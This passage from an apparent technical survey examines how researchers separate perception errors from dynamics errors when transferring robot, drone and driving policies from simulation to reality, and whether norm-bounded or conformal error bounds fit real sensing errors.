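- "Unmodeled effects": slack in the motors, delayed and noisy commands, small random pushes on the block, and tracking markers that froze for a moment.

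They trained five policies and gave each one ten trials on the real hand, mixing the order in case the hand changed during the tests. A motion-capture system tracked markers on the block. At a different time, they compared policies trained with and without observation noise, using three ordinary cameras and a neural network to estimate the block's position. The last column of the table pairs every trial of the fully trained policy with every trial of the other policy and gives the share of these 100 pairs in which the fully trained policy reached more targets. Ties count as half, so 50 per cent means no difference.

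| Left out of training | Tracking | Median targets | Mean | Pairs won by full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Markers | 13 | 18.8 | – |
| Observation noise | Markers | 8.5 | 15.1 | 54% |
| Physics randomization | Markers | 2 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Unmodeled effects | Markers | 2 | 3.5 | 85% |
| All three | Markers | 0 | 1.1 | 94% |
| Nothing | Cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 | – |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 | 74% |

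With marker tracking, training with observation noise made little difference. The median fell from 13 to 8.5 without it, but the fully trained policy did better in barely more than half the pairs. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute this to the low noise of their motion-capture system, which has a rated accuracy of about 0.02 millimetres. The camera network was off by about 9 millimetres on real images. With the cameras, training without observation noise lowered the median further, from 11.5 to 3.5. This result is still only suggestive, because two equally good policies would differ by that much in about 8 per cent of such tests.

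The effect of observation noise therefore depends on the sensor, and the marker results alone could wrongly suggest that perception hardly matters for robot hands. The researchers had also avoided some sensing problems by not giving the policy the hand's built-in touch and joint-angle readings, partly because the noise in those sensors would have been hard to simulate or calibrate.

The unmodeled effects whose removal caused the fall from 13 to 2 also include both dynamics errors (slack motors and delayed commands) and a perception error (a frozen marker). The researchers removed all of them together, so this test can't show how much each contributed.

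### What an ablation measures

An ablation measures how much a policy depends on one kind of training, not what share of failures a source causes. The hand reached 11 fewer targets when training left out physics randomization, 11 fewer when it left out the unmodeled effects, and 4.5 fewer when it left out observation noise. These losses add up to 26.5, about twice the 13-target gap between full training and none, so they can't be shares of the failures. They overlap because a policy that lacks any one important kind of training drops the block early, after which removing another kind can lower its count only a little further.

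Ablated policies also fail for different reasons from the fully trained policy that researchers would deploy. Suppose the full policy fails in 20 of 100 trials, 18 times because the camera loses the object and twice because the object slips. A policy trained without physics randomization fails 70 times, and one trained without observation noise fails 22 times. Removing physics randomization raises the failure rate by 50 percentage points and removing observation noise raises it by 2, yet perception causes 90 per cent of the full policy's failures. This could easily happen if physics randomization had already prevented most of the slipping, while observation noise, which adds small position errors, did not help when the fingers hid the object completely.

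Something similar may have happened with the OpenAI hand. Its most common failure was dropping the block while the wrist tilted down. When the researchers trained a policy with that joint locked, the median number of targets reached on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5. In simulation, locking the joint hardly changed the mean (43.4 before and 44.2 after), which suggests that the simulator got something about tilting wrong. The error could have been in the simulated wrist, in the contact between fingers and block, or in the tracking, and the ablation doesn't show which.

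The loss also depends on the policy's design. The hand's policy had a memory, so it could learn from its first movements how this particular block behaved. After five seconds of simulated handling, its memory could be used to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80 per cent of cases. Policies without memory reached medians of only 3 and 3.5 targets on the real hand, even with every randomization. Leaving out physics randomization could therefore have lowered their medians by at most 3.5 targets, compared with 11 for the policy with memory, even though the friction and motors were the same.

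### Delays, motors and wider ranges

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated the block task at NVIDIA with a cheaper four-fingered hand and three ordinary cameras. In simulation, they sometimes delayed the block's measured position, refreshed it less often, or delayed the commands to the fingers. Because the fingers often hid the block from the cameras, the position estimate sometimes jumped, so the team also replaced it with a random position in up to 30 per cent of the training steps.

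An algorithm set the range over which most of the parameters varied. It widened a range when the policy averaged more than 20 targets at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the average was below 5. The range for the multiplier on the object's friction grew from 0.3 to 0.9 at the start to 0.01 to 1.6 at the end. The maximum command latency grew from zero to 1.5 control steps, or about 50 milliseconds.

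These ranges show how much variation the policy could cope with in simulation, not how much each source matters. The real block's friction, for example, did not vary a hundredfold. The policy trained with automatic ranges did better on the real hand than one trained with hand-tuned ranges, averaging 21 to 28 targets on different days instead of 10 to 15. The two policies differed in their physics, sensing and command ranges, so comparing them doesn't separate perception from dynamics.

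Handa and colleagues also tested one policy on three different days, with ten trials each day, and got medians of 14, 20.5 and 12. Some of that variation is chance, but it is larger than the drop from 13 to 8.5 that OpenAI saw when it trained without observation noise. Researchers who compare two kinds of training should therefore alternate trials of each on the same day, as OpenAI did for its first five policies.

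Motors need a model of their own, because they don't deliver what the software asks for at once. A common approximation for a rotor's speed ω is

dω/dt = (ω_command − ω) / τ

where τ is the time the motor needs to cover about 63 per cent of the change. Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025), in *SkyDreamer*, used a τ of 0.03 seconds for a racing drone that receives 90 commands a second. By the time the next command arrives, the rotor has made only about 31 per cent of the change. A policy trained with instant motors would expect more than three times as much. They also simulated a delay of 33 milliseconds for images and 11 for commands. At 13 metres per second, the drone moves 43 centimetres during the image delay alone.

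For legged robots, researchers such as Hwangbo and colleagues have used actuator models fitted to data from the real actuators (*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, 2019). An actuator model addresses only the physical response, so comparing a robot's performance with and without one comes closer to isolating dynamics than removing OpenAI's mixed group does. This comparison still measures what the training needs, for the reasons given above.

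### Adding one gap at a time

Researchers can also degrade the real-world setup in one known way, instead of removing something from the training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *TRANSIC* with a robot arm that assembles furniture. A person watched the arm and took over when it made mistakes, and a second policy learned from those corrections. The method is meant to correct for all the differences between simulation and reality together, without anyone having to identify them.

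To test it, they deliberately created five gaps and ran 20 trials with each. The last column shows the robot's success rate on the same task in the main experiment, without the added gap.

| Added gap | How they created it | Task | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception error | Random shifts to a quarter of the points in the robot's 3D view | Grasp a table leg | 95% |
| Inaccurate controller | The arm stopped after 80 to 95 per cent of each commanded movement | Insert the leg | 45% |
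| Different body | Gripper fingers 9 centimetres shorter | Screw in the leg | 85% |
| Different friction | Friction tape on the tabletop | Push the tabletop into a corner | 100% |
| Different object | A light bulb instead of a table leg | Grasp the object | 95% |

The method succeeded in an average of 77 per cent of trials across the five gaps. The best alternative, an earlier method called IWR that also learns from human corrections, succeeded in 18 per cent.

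This design can show that a particular gap is enough to make a policy fail. If a robot grasps a leg reliably but starts missing when someone scrambles its 3D view, the scrambling is responsible. The test also uses a real arm and real contact, a clear advantage over simulation.

But these results can't rank perception against dynamics, because the perception error and the friction change were tested on different tasks. Inserting a leg was much harder than pushing a tabletop even without an added sim-to-real gap, so a lower success rate with the inaccurate controller than with the friction tape wouldn't show that the controller was the bigger problem. Only the perception error and the light bulb were tested on the same task. A light bulb differs from a table leg both in how it looks and in how it behaves when gripped, so that comparison can't separate perception from dynamics either.

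The sizes of the gaps are arbitrary too. Few robots will ever have fingers 9 centimetres shorter than expected, while friction changes all the time. For a fair ranking, researchers would have to use one task and match each gap to errors measured in normal use. They would also need more trials, because 15 successes out of 20 gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of about 53 to 89 per cent.

The effect of a gap also depends on the policy. Averaging the ordinary success rates over the same list of tasks gives 84 per cent for Jiang and colleagues' method and 45 per cent for IWR. The five gaps therefore lowered the success rate of Jiang and colleagues' method by about 7 points and that of IWR by about 27. This comparison is rough, because the researchers also trained policies on corrections collected under the added gaps. Still, the same changes to the same robot affected one policy far more than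 the other, so researchers cannot assume that a gap's measured effect will apply to another robot.

### A real drone with simulated eyes

Another way to isolate dynamics is to keep the real machine and replace its sensors. In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a racing drone directly from 64 by 64 pixel images. In the real test, the drone flew a figure-of-eight course, but the policy never received real camera images. A motion-capture system measured where the drone was, and a computer rendered the view from that point in the simulated world. The policy's commands then went to the real drone by radio.

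The images came from the same renderer as in training, so nearly all the remaining difference between simulation and real flight was in the drone's physical response. The drone flew at up to 9 metres per second, and Romero and colleagues found that its path and speed closely resembled those in simulation. They concluded that the gap between their dynamics model and the real drone was minimal.

The test supports the slightly weaker conclusion that the dynamics gap was too small to upset this policy on this course. The policy saw a new image at every step and could correct its mistakes, like the slipping robot described earlier that still stopped on its mark. Command replay would test the transition model more strictly. The comparison also relies on plotted paths, with no reported average distance between them. Verraest and colleagues point out that the researchers had capped the drone's thrust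 in software. Errors in the simulated motors and aerodynamics are less likely to show when a drone flies well below its physical limits.

If the drone had crashed, the cause could still have been a perception error, because motion capture, rendering and radio all take time and could have delayed the images. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists two more possible causes. In a "distribution gap", training did not cover the starting positions, objects or tasks that the robot meets. In an "objective gap", the simulator counts a failure as a success, such as when a part is inserted to the right depth but would not hold in a real fixture.

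This test also can't measure how much a real camera would hurt the drone's performance. Romero and colleagues leave the transfer to real images for future work. The reverse experiment, with real images and simulated physics, is harder to set up because someone has to move a real camera to wherever the simulated drone goes.

### Measuring both errors on one drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues measured perception errors and dynamics errors separately. Their drone, Swift, raced three human champions using only its own sensors and won 15 of 25 races.

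They first flew a policy on positions from motion capture while recording what the drone's own sensors reported. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in total, gave them two sets of errors. The perception errors were the differences between the drone's estimate of its state and the motion-capture measurement. The dynamics errors were the differences between its real acceleration and the simulated one. They fitted a model to each and trained the policy further in the corrected simulator:

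reported state = true state + e(true state)

real acceleration = simulated acceleration + d(state, commanded thrust)

The perception error e was largely random, partly because fast flight blurs the camera image, which makes the position estimate drift. The researchers modelled it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can generate many plausible error histories, each changing smoothly over time. The dynamics error d was mostly repeatable, so they modelled it by averaging the five most similar moments in the recorded data.

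Measuring the errors themselves on one machine and one course shows more about the sources than an ablation does. But the errors have no common scale, since the perception errors are in metres, metres per second and degrees, while the dynamics errors are accelerations. Nobody can tell which is larger without testing their effect on the flight.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran that test in simulation, pairing simple or realistic aerodynamics with exact or noisy measurements, the same four combinations as in the invented example earlier. They compared Swift with a policy trained only in the ideal simulator, a policy with domain randomization, and a method that followed a precomputed fastest path.

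| | Simple aerodynamics | Realistic aerodynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact measurements** | All four complete the course | Only Swift completes a lap |
| **Noisy measurements** | Only Swift completes a lap | Only Swift completes a lap |

For the three alternatives, either gap alone was enough to prevent a single completed lap. This is strong evidence that both gaps matter for a drone flown near its limits, but it can't show which matters more, because each alone already caused total failure. The failure rate is 0 per cent with neither gap and 100 per cent with either or both, so the Shapley values are equal. They would also be equal if one gap were barely large enough to cause a crash and the other were ten times larger. Smaller versions of both gaps, with some laps completed in every cell, would have been more informative.

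Swift completed the course in all four settings and was only slightly slower with the gaps. Swift had an advantage in this comparison because its training used data from real flights. When the researchers gave the alternatives the same model of the perception errors, they all completed more of the course under noisy measurements, but only Swift finished reliably. The simulated noise also did not depend on where the policy pointed the camera. On a real drone, pointing the camera away from the next gate makes the position estimate less accurate, so the policy's own decisions cause part of the perception error.

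Swift lost ten races. Four of the losses involved a collision with the opponent, four involved a collision with a gate, and two happened because Swift was slower. These categories don't separate perception from dynamics, even though the team had modelled both in detail.

### Tests of both gaps since 2025

The 2025 SkyDreamer drone used images from its own camera instead of simulated ones, and it carried its own computer. A network marks which pixels belong to a gate, and the policy turns this outline, together with readings of rotation and motor speed, directly into motor commands. Verraest and colleagues tested three setups on small indoor courses, with five flights of five laps for each setup.

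Tests on one of the courses, an inverted loop, varied both sensing and physical response. The network outlined plain orange gates almost perfectly, but its outlines of dark gates with logos were poor, and it sometimes marked background machinery as a gate. On one flight with the orange gates, the highest motor speed fell by about 30 per cent as the battery ran down, to below any value in the training. The drone completed every lap in all conditions, and its laps with the poor outlines were no slower.

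The total of 75 laps without a crash excludes one flight that the researchers had to abort because the software never registered that the drone had passed a gate. They traced this to a small error in the drone's estimate of its own position and changed the threshold afterwards. They also covered part of the room that the network kept mistaking for a gate. Both problems involved perception, so the few difficulties described in these tests point more to sensing than to dynamics, even though neither caused a crash.

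The tests also can't show whether the two gaps make each other worse, because the researchers didn't fly with poor outlines and a weak battery at once. The obvious next experiment would test one policy under all four combinations of outline quality and battery strength. It would need many more laps or a harder course, because with no crashes in 25 laps, the Wilson interval for the crash rate still extends to about 13 per cent, and laps within one flight aren't independent.

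Failures are harder to attribute in longer tasks. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Stage Pick-and-Place with a Legged Mobile Manipulator*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm to find a coloured cube, carry it to a basket and drop it in. The robot learned entirely in simulation and succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time in reality, using one camera on its wrist. That rate alone doesn't show whether the failures came from the search, the walking or the grasp. The researchers first trained a "teacher" policy that received exact positions for every object in view, then a "student" policy that worked from the camera images. Running both in the same simulator would show how much performance the robot loses by relying on images, with the physics held constant. It would not measure the extra difficulty of real images.

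*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina et al., 2025) comes closer to attributing individual failures. Its robot uses a learned model to predict what each action will do, such as whether a push will leave an object inside a box. When the result differs from the prediction, the robot rebuilds the scene and repeats the action in a simulator. If the simulated result matches the real one, the simulator was right and the robot's prediction was wrong. Under the definitions used here, this would usually be a dynamics error, because the object did not respond as the planner's model assumed. If the simulated result doesn't match, the robot records a sim-to-real gap.

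The term "sim-to-real gap" covers noisy sensing, an inaccurate controller and wrong physics. When Huang and colleagues added random noise to the robot's real 3D measurements, the measured gap grew and the robot succeeded less often, although the objects and the arm had not changed. An engineer who took the gap to mean wrong physics would have misdiagnosed the cause.

The result also depends on the rebuilt scene, which uses simple shapes and preset friction. If the simulated box is a centimetre wider than the real one, an object that jammed in reality may slide in during the rerun. The robot then records a sim-to-real gap, even if its prediction would have been wrong in an accurate copy of the scene.

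## Testing whether real sensing errors fit inside a norm bound

Kaufmann and colleagues used motion capture to measure the racing drone Swift's true position while it estimated its own. Records like these can also test whether real errors fit the norm-bounded observation adversary, which may shift each reading by up to ε. The bound describes a machine's sensing well if nearly all of the machine's real errors are smaller than ε and the machine could plausibly make the errors that the bound permits. A certificate leaves out real errors if ε is too small, but if ε is too large, the policy has to handle errors that never happen, and often no policy can handle them all.

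### Measuring the errors

An engineer needs two records with matching timestamps: what the perception software reported, and the true state from a better instrument. Indoors that can be motion capture, and outdoors it can be precise satellite positioning with hand-corrected labels. The timing matters, because at 15 metres per second, clocks that disagree by 0.05 seconds create a false error of 75 centimetres. The error at step t is then

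e_t = reported state − true state

Rare large errors matter more than the average error. If position errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, an error above 50 centimetres would occur about once in 1.7 million readings. If the log contains 20 of them in 100,000 readings, an ε based on the standard deviation will be too small. Even if n independent readings contain no error above ε, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 100,000 readings at ten a second, that is one large error every 56 minutes. Readings from the same drive aren't independent, so the actual upper limit is higher.

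The engineer should also split the errors by scene. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) did this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* for Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from images that the researchers had blurred. Over 4,000 runs of 90 steps, the errors were much larger at some positions than at others. A single ε has to cover the worst position, so it is larger than necessary everywhere else.

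To check persistence for missed objects, the engineer counts two things: how often a detected object disappears in the next frame (a), and how often a missed one comes back (b). If these chances stay constant,

share of frames missed = a / (a + b)

average gap = 1 / b frames

Two detectors can both miss an object in 10 per cent of frames but lose it for different lengths of time. If the misses are independent, the probability b of detecting the object in the frame after a miss is 0.9, and the average gap is 1.1 frames. If b is 0.05, the average gap is 20 frames. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres during that longer gap.

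### Pixels, object lists and state estimates

Some perception errors have no obvious size. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) lists four kinds: missed objects, invented objects, objects in the wrong class, and objects with wrong parameters, such as position or dimensions. Only the last kind has a natural distance, and even then it is hard to combine errors measured in different units. Li and Yang ask how a velocity error of 5 metres per second compares with a size that is 25 per cent too large. A norm over both quantities implies an answer, but that answer changes if the engineer measures speed in kilometres per hour.

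Whether an error fits inside the bound also depends on what the bound applies to. If it applies to pixels, the choice of norm can reverse the order of two changes. Take a greyscale image of 400 by 600 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255:

| Change to the image | Largest change in one pixel | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 10 levels brighter | 10 | 4,899 |
| The 800 pixels showing a pedestrian altered by 100 levels | 100 | 2,828 |

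Most detectors should still detect the pedestrian after the first change, but the second could hide the pedestrian. An ε of 10 permits only the first change if the norm is the largest single change, while an ε of 3,000 permits only the second if the norm is straight-line distance. Blur and changes in brightness can affect every pixel without hiding anything.

A bound on object lists is hard to set because a list of three objects and a list of four have no natural distance between them. An engineer can define one by adding a penalty of, say, 10 metres for each missing object, but then whether a missed pedestrian fits inside the bound depends on the penalty chosen.

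A bound on the error in the estimated state can cover missed objects, but it often has to be too large to be useful. The earlier car brakes whenever it measures an obstacle less than 20 metres away. If its detector misses an obstacle at 15 metres and reports that the road is clear for 100 metres, the error is 85 metres. An ε of 85 metres would let the adversary hide every obstacle the car meets, so no braking rule could pass.

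For the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, the size of the sensing error depends heavily on whether it is measured in the camera's pixels or in the velocity estimate. The camera apparently took accurate pictures of the featureless sand, so the pixel error would be about zero. The velocity estimate on Flight 71 was probably off by several times the largest drift in tests, so an ε taken from those tests would have been far too small.

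### What missed detections do to a driving system

A perception error model is a statistical model of a perception system's mistakes. Engineers use it in place of the real sensors to provide a planner's input. They normally fit the model to data, but Piazzoni and colleagues built theirs by hand to see which kinds of error matter. They connected the planner from Apollo 3.5 to a driving simulator and added errors to the true list of objects. They ran each experiment at least 30 times.

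In the first scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. A two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of each change depends only on the current state, determined when the vehicle ahead disappeared from the list and reappeared. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75 per cent and then levelled off. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. If the gaps were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate.

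The second scenario had a pedestrian in the road. Piazzoni and colleagues added independent random errors to the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12 per cent in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. At 15 metres, that is 1.8 metres in distance and about 40 centimetres sideways. The car's clearance from the pedestrian hardly changed.

This is weak evidence that position errors are harmless. When the pedestrian was standing still, Apollo failed even with perfect perception, so noise could hardly make the results worse. Independent errors also tend to cancel over time. Averaging ten of them reduces a standard deviation of 1.8 metres to about 57 centimetres, but it does not reduce a constant error of 1.8 metres.

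Piazzoni and colleagues also tested a different error, in a scenario built to resemble the Uber crash in Tempe. The car received a crossing pedestrian's exact position in every frame, but the software sometimes lost track and treated the pedestrian as a new object, so it couldn't work out a velocity. Safety fell as this became more frequent. When the chance of losing track approached one half, the planner failed to predict the pedestrian's path and did not brake. This error would have a size of zero under a norm bound on position. A bound that included velocity could register it, but only if the software reported a definite wrong velocity.

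Control engineers have since put several kinds of error into one equation. In *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write the measurement at step k as

y(k) = Cᵢ x(k) + Dᵢ w(k) + Eᵢ v(k)

Here x is how far the car is from its intended distance and speed relative to the vehicle ahead. The index i switches randomly between modes such as "detected" and "missed", following a Markov chain. w is Gaussian noise, and v is a bias of limited size. Only v resembles the norm-bounded adversary, so on this account the adversary covers one of the three kinds of error.

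In the simulation, the car failed to detect the vehicle ahead in 40 per cent of time steps. Over 200 trials, two controllers designed for such misses avoided collisions, while a standard car-following rule did not reliably avoid them. The simulation is a weak test of the bounded term, because the bias was tiny and constant.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, leaves out bias and compares two miss rates. At both rates, the average gap in detection was a quarter of a second and the vehicle ahead kept changing speed. When the car missed that vehicle 11 per cent of the time, all four controllers coped, though two performed much worse than the others. At 43 per cent, three of the four failed, and there were collisions. How often gaps occur can therefore matter as well as how long they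 last, which qualifies the result from Apollo.

The one controller that coped had an advantage, because its design used the miss rate and noise level, which Yan and colleagues assume the engineer knows in advance. They acknowledge that both may change with weather, traffic and light. The simulated cars also kept receiving a speed measurement during each gap, which a real car might not.

### A model fitted to real detectors

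In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) fitted an error model to three camera-based object detectors. They used nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recordings of real driving, each 20 seconds long. The model is a neural network that takes the true scene and generates a list of detections with missed, invented and misplaced objects. It can also produce linked errors, such as the same car appearing twice at different distances.

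For comparison, the researchers built a simpler model that adds Gaussian errors of a fixed spread for each class of object and drops objects at random. They measured how far each model's error curves were from the real detector's. For the detector DETR3D, the mismatch in position error was about nine times as large with the simple model as with EMPERROR. Independent noise described this detector poorly even when fitted to the detector's own mistakes.

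They then turned EMPERROR into an adversary. The model describes each object's error pattern with a code of 32 numbers, and a search adjusts the codes until the planner's path for the next three seconds hits something. Each number has to stay within κ standard deviations of its average. This is also a bound, but it limits the code instead of the distance between true and reported boxes. The results for the detector BEVFormer were:

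| Limit κ | Scenes with a planned collision |
|---|---|
| 0 (the most likely errors) | 3.36% |
| 1 | 4.47% |
| 2 | 5.27% |
| 3 | 6.20% |

The rate rises by 85 per cent from the first row to the last. But Hanselmann and colleagues found that the successful attacks were about the same size as DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller, so size alone doesn't separate dangerous errors from harmless ones.

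This result partly supports modeling sensing errors as an adversary, because errors of ordinary size can combine to cause a collision, and random sampling might take a long time to find such a combination. But EMPERROR's adversary can add or remove objects, and it stays close to mistakes that a real detector makes. An adversary limited only by a fixed distance around the true boxes can't add or remove objects, and its errors don't have to resemble a real detector's.

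The 6.20 per cent is not an estimate of how often such collisions would happen, because the limit lets all 32 numbers sit three standard deviations from their averages at once. Random draws would almost never produce that, although the search does penalize unlikely codes. The planner's path was also never driven. A real car would plan again a moment later with new detections, so this test can't show what happens when an error persists.

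### Misread traffic lights

The four misread traffic lights in the Munich road test allow a rough calculation about persistence. It needs some assumptions:

- The software misreads 1 per cent of frames, each independently of the others.
- Three misread frames in a row cause a failure.
- The camera sees each light for 100 frames.
- The van passes 316 lights, or about 12 on each of its 26 trips.

A run of three can start at any of 98 frames, so the chance of a failure at one light is about 98 × 0.01³, or 1 in 10,000. For 316 lights, the expected number of failures is about 0.03, but the Munich test had four. Under these assumptions, the chance of four or more is about 1 in 27 million.

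Either the errors weren't independent or the 1 per cent misreading rate is wrong. If the errors were independent, the software would have to misread about 5 per cent of frames to produce four failures. Only the frame-by-frame log could settle this, but errors that persist across frames are the more natural explanation. A camera's view of a light hardly changes from one frame to the next, so whatever caused one misreading will probably still be there.

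A little persistence is enough to close the difference. If the share of misread frames stays at 1 per cent, but the chance of misreading a frame straight after a misread one is 12 per cent instead of 1, the expected number of failures rises from 0.03 to about four. A test engineer who measured only the share of misread frames would see no change.

The adversary can represent persistent errors, since it can make the same shift in every frame, but it can't be used to estimate how often failures happen. It can cause a failure at all 316 lights if ε is large enough to turn red into green in all of these images, and it causes none if ε is too small to do so in any of them. The van failed at about 1 per cent of the assumed 316 lights.

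The adversary is also too strong because it can choose each error to do the most harm at that moment, for example by moving the reported lane to the left just as the car drifts right. A badly mounted camera shifts the lane in the same direction all day. A policy that has to withstand the adversary may therefore drive more cautiously than the camera's real errors require.

A single budget for the whole run, like the one in Li and colleagues' certificates, has the opposite problem. A repeated shift uses more of the budget than a single one, so the budget limits long-lasting errors most tightly, and those errors caused the most trouble for Apollo when it followed another car.

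### Learning the bound from measured errors

Defenders of norm bounds can reply that nobody has to guess ε. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, learn it from data, and design the controller so that the bound stays valid. They start from the observation that a vision system is usually most accurate near the places where engineers trained it. Let e be the largest perception error during a run and d the greatest distance from the training data. Then

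e ≤ R₀ + S·d

d ≤ D + Φ·e

R₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S is how fast the error can grow with distance from it. D is how far the vehicle would stray with perfect perception, and Φ is how strongly the controller turns perception errors into movement. Substituting the second line into the first gives

e ≤ (R₀ + S·D) / (1 − S·Φ)

as long as S·Φ is less than 1. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the S before D, but the substitution requires it.)

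Suppose R₀ is 0.1 metres, D is 0.5 metres and Φ is 2. If S is 0.2, the error stays below about 0.33 metres. If S is 0.4, the limit is 1.5 metres. If S is 0.5, there is no limit, because each error can move the vehicle to a place where the next error is at least as large. The engineers must also have measured S as far from the training data as the vehicle can get, which is about 1.2 metres when S is 0.2.

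Dean and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network that estimated position from dashboard images. Controllers that met the condition stayed near the training data, while standard controllers drifted away from it until perception and control both failed. This is an advantage over an arbitrary ε, because the controller helps keep the errors small.

The guarantee requires known, linear dynamics, so it takes the transition model T as given. It also requires errors that change gradually. Suppose a detector stops registering a van when the car moves 10 centimetres, and the reported free distance jumps by 20 metres. S is then at least 200, so Φ would have to be below 0.005, and the controller would barely respond to its camera.

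The third requirement is dense data. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) shows that the number of samples needed for guarantees at every point grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten samples along each dimension, two dimensions take 100 samples and six take a million. Engineers can reduce the work by first finding how much error the controller can tolerate. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simulated Segway and uses the method to guide where to sample.

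### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from past runs, doesn't require gradual errors. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, simulated 500 runs of a vehicle avoiding obstacles and recorded the largest error in each. For a guarantee at the 95 per cent level, they sorted these 500 numbers and took the one at position

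⌈(500 + 1) × 0.95⌉ = 476

counting from the smallest. With at least 95 per cent probability, a new run's errors stay within that limit at every sampled moment. Their controller then treats each obstacle as larger by this margin, plus an allowance for error growth between samples.

The method allows errors that persist or depend on the scene, because it counts each run as a single observation. It mainly requires calibration runs and new runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new controller, city or season can break this condition. Engineers also need to know the true state during calibration, and the safety guarantee requires a model of the estimator and valid limits on how fast errors grow.

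The simulated example was an easy case because its measurement noise never exceeded a fixed limit and no obstacle went undetected. Its error measure also combined position and velocity in one number, which again raises Li and Yang's question about units.

The 95 per cent is an average over runs, so the rate can be much lower for some groups of runs. Suppose 90 per cent of runs are dry, with 99 per cent of them inside the limit, and the rest are wet, with only 59 per cent inside. The overall figure is still 95 per cent. Calibrating separately for rain would fix this, if the engineers thought of rain beforehand. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests robust versions of the method for differences between simulation and reality. The engineer then has to decide how large a difference to allow for, which means setting another bound like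 ε.

### From one step to a thousand

Some conformal guarantees apply to one observation at a time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a system for guiding aircraft on taxiways. For each camera image, the system computes a set of positions that includes the true one with a chosen probability, and it permits only actions that are acceptable for every position in the set. The paper also bounds the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, but its proof assumes perfect perception.

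Good coverage at each step can mean very little over a long run. With 99 per cent coverage per step, a run of 1,000 steps has on average ten steps outside the limit. How many runs stay inside it throughout depends on how those steps cluster:

| How the errors fall | Runs inside the limit throughout |
|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 0.004% |
| In spells of 20 steps on average | About 60% |
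| All in the same 1% of runs | 99% |

The first figure is 0.99 to the power of 1,000. The second assumes the same kind of two-state chain as for missed objects. When errors persist, more runs stay within the limit throughout, but the runs that leave it stay outside for longer. An engineer who does not know how the errors cluster cannot guarantee that any run will stay within the limit, because a 1 per cent chance of exceeding it at each of 1,000 steps could mean that every run exceeds it at least once.

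To guarantee 99 per cent coverage for the whole run in this way, the engineer has to divide the permitted 1 per cent among the 1,000 steps, so each step needs 99.999 per cent coverage. A finite conformal limit at that level requires at least 99,999 calibration runs. Scoring each run by its largest error, as Jahanshahi and Chen do, requires only 99 or more, but one bad moment in a run then sets the limit for all of it.

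Geng and colleagues get a tighter result by giving each region of the state space its own error limit and dividing the permitted 5 per cent among the regions. With seven regions, the range of positions that Mountain Car could reach, added up over all steps, was 4.36, compared with a best result of 5.51 from a method whose limits varied over time. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed inside the regional limits 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.2 per cent for the other method. But the safety calculation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the car's possible paths kept crossing from one region into another.

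Even a guarantee for a whole run depends on how long the run is. Jahanshahi and Chen's example covers five seconds. An hour of driving contains 720 runs of that length, and with a 95 per cent guarantee, an average of 36 of them could include an error outside the limit. Most of those errors might be harmless, but the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

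## Testing whether an observation adversary can stand in for dynamics errors

An observation adversary that resembles few real sensing errors could still be useful if training against it also prepared a policy for dynamics errors. Both kinds of error can make a robot miss its intended position, so training against one might also protect against the other.

Consider a car that approaches a stop line at 15 metres per second. Its controller brakes as hard as the road allows once the measured distance to the line equals the stopping distance on a dry road, which is

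d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed, and μ and g are friction and gravity, as before. With friction of 0.8, the car needs 14.3 metres. With friction of 0.4, it needs 28.7, so on a wet road it stops 14.3 metres past the line.

Suppose instead that the road is dry but the distance reading is 0.5 metres too long. The car brakes half a metre late and stops half a metre past the line. It would stop in the same place with an accurate reading and friction of about 0.77. To overshoot as far as it did in the wet, the reading would have to be more than 14 metres too long.

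| Speed | Reading error that matches a fall in friction from 0.8 to 0.4 | Friction that matches a reading error of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.6 m | 0.61 |
| 15 m/s | 14.3 m | 0.77 |
| 30 m/s | 57.4 m | 0.79 |

The matching error grows with the square of the speed, so no single ε corresponds to one wet road. The matching error also depends on which outcome has to match. If a wall stands at the line, the car hits it at 10.6 metres per second in the wet, and a distance reading 7.2 metres too long gives the same impact speed on a dry road.

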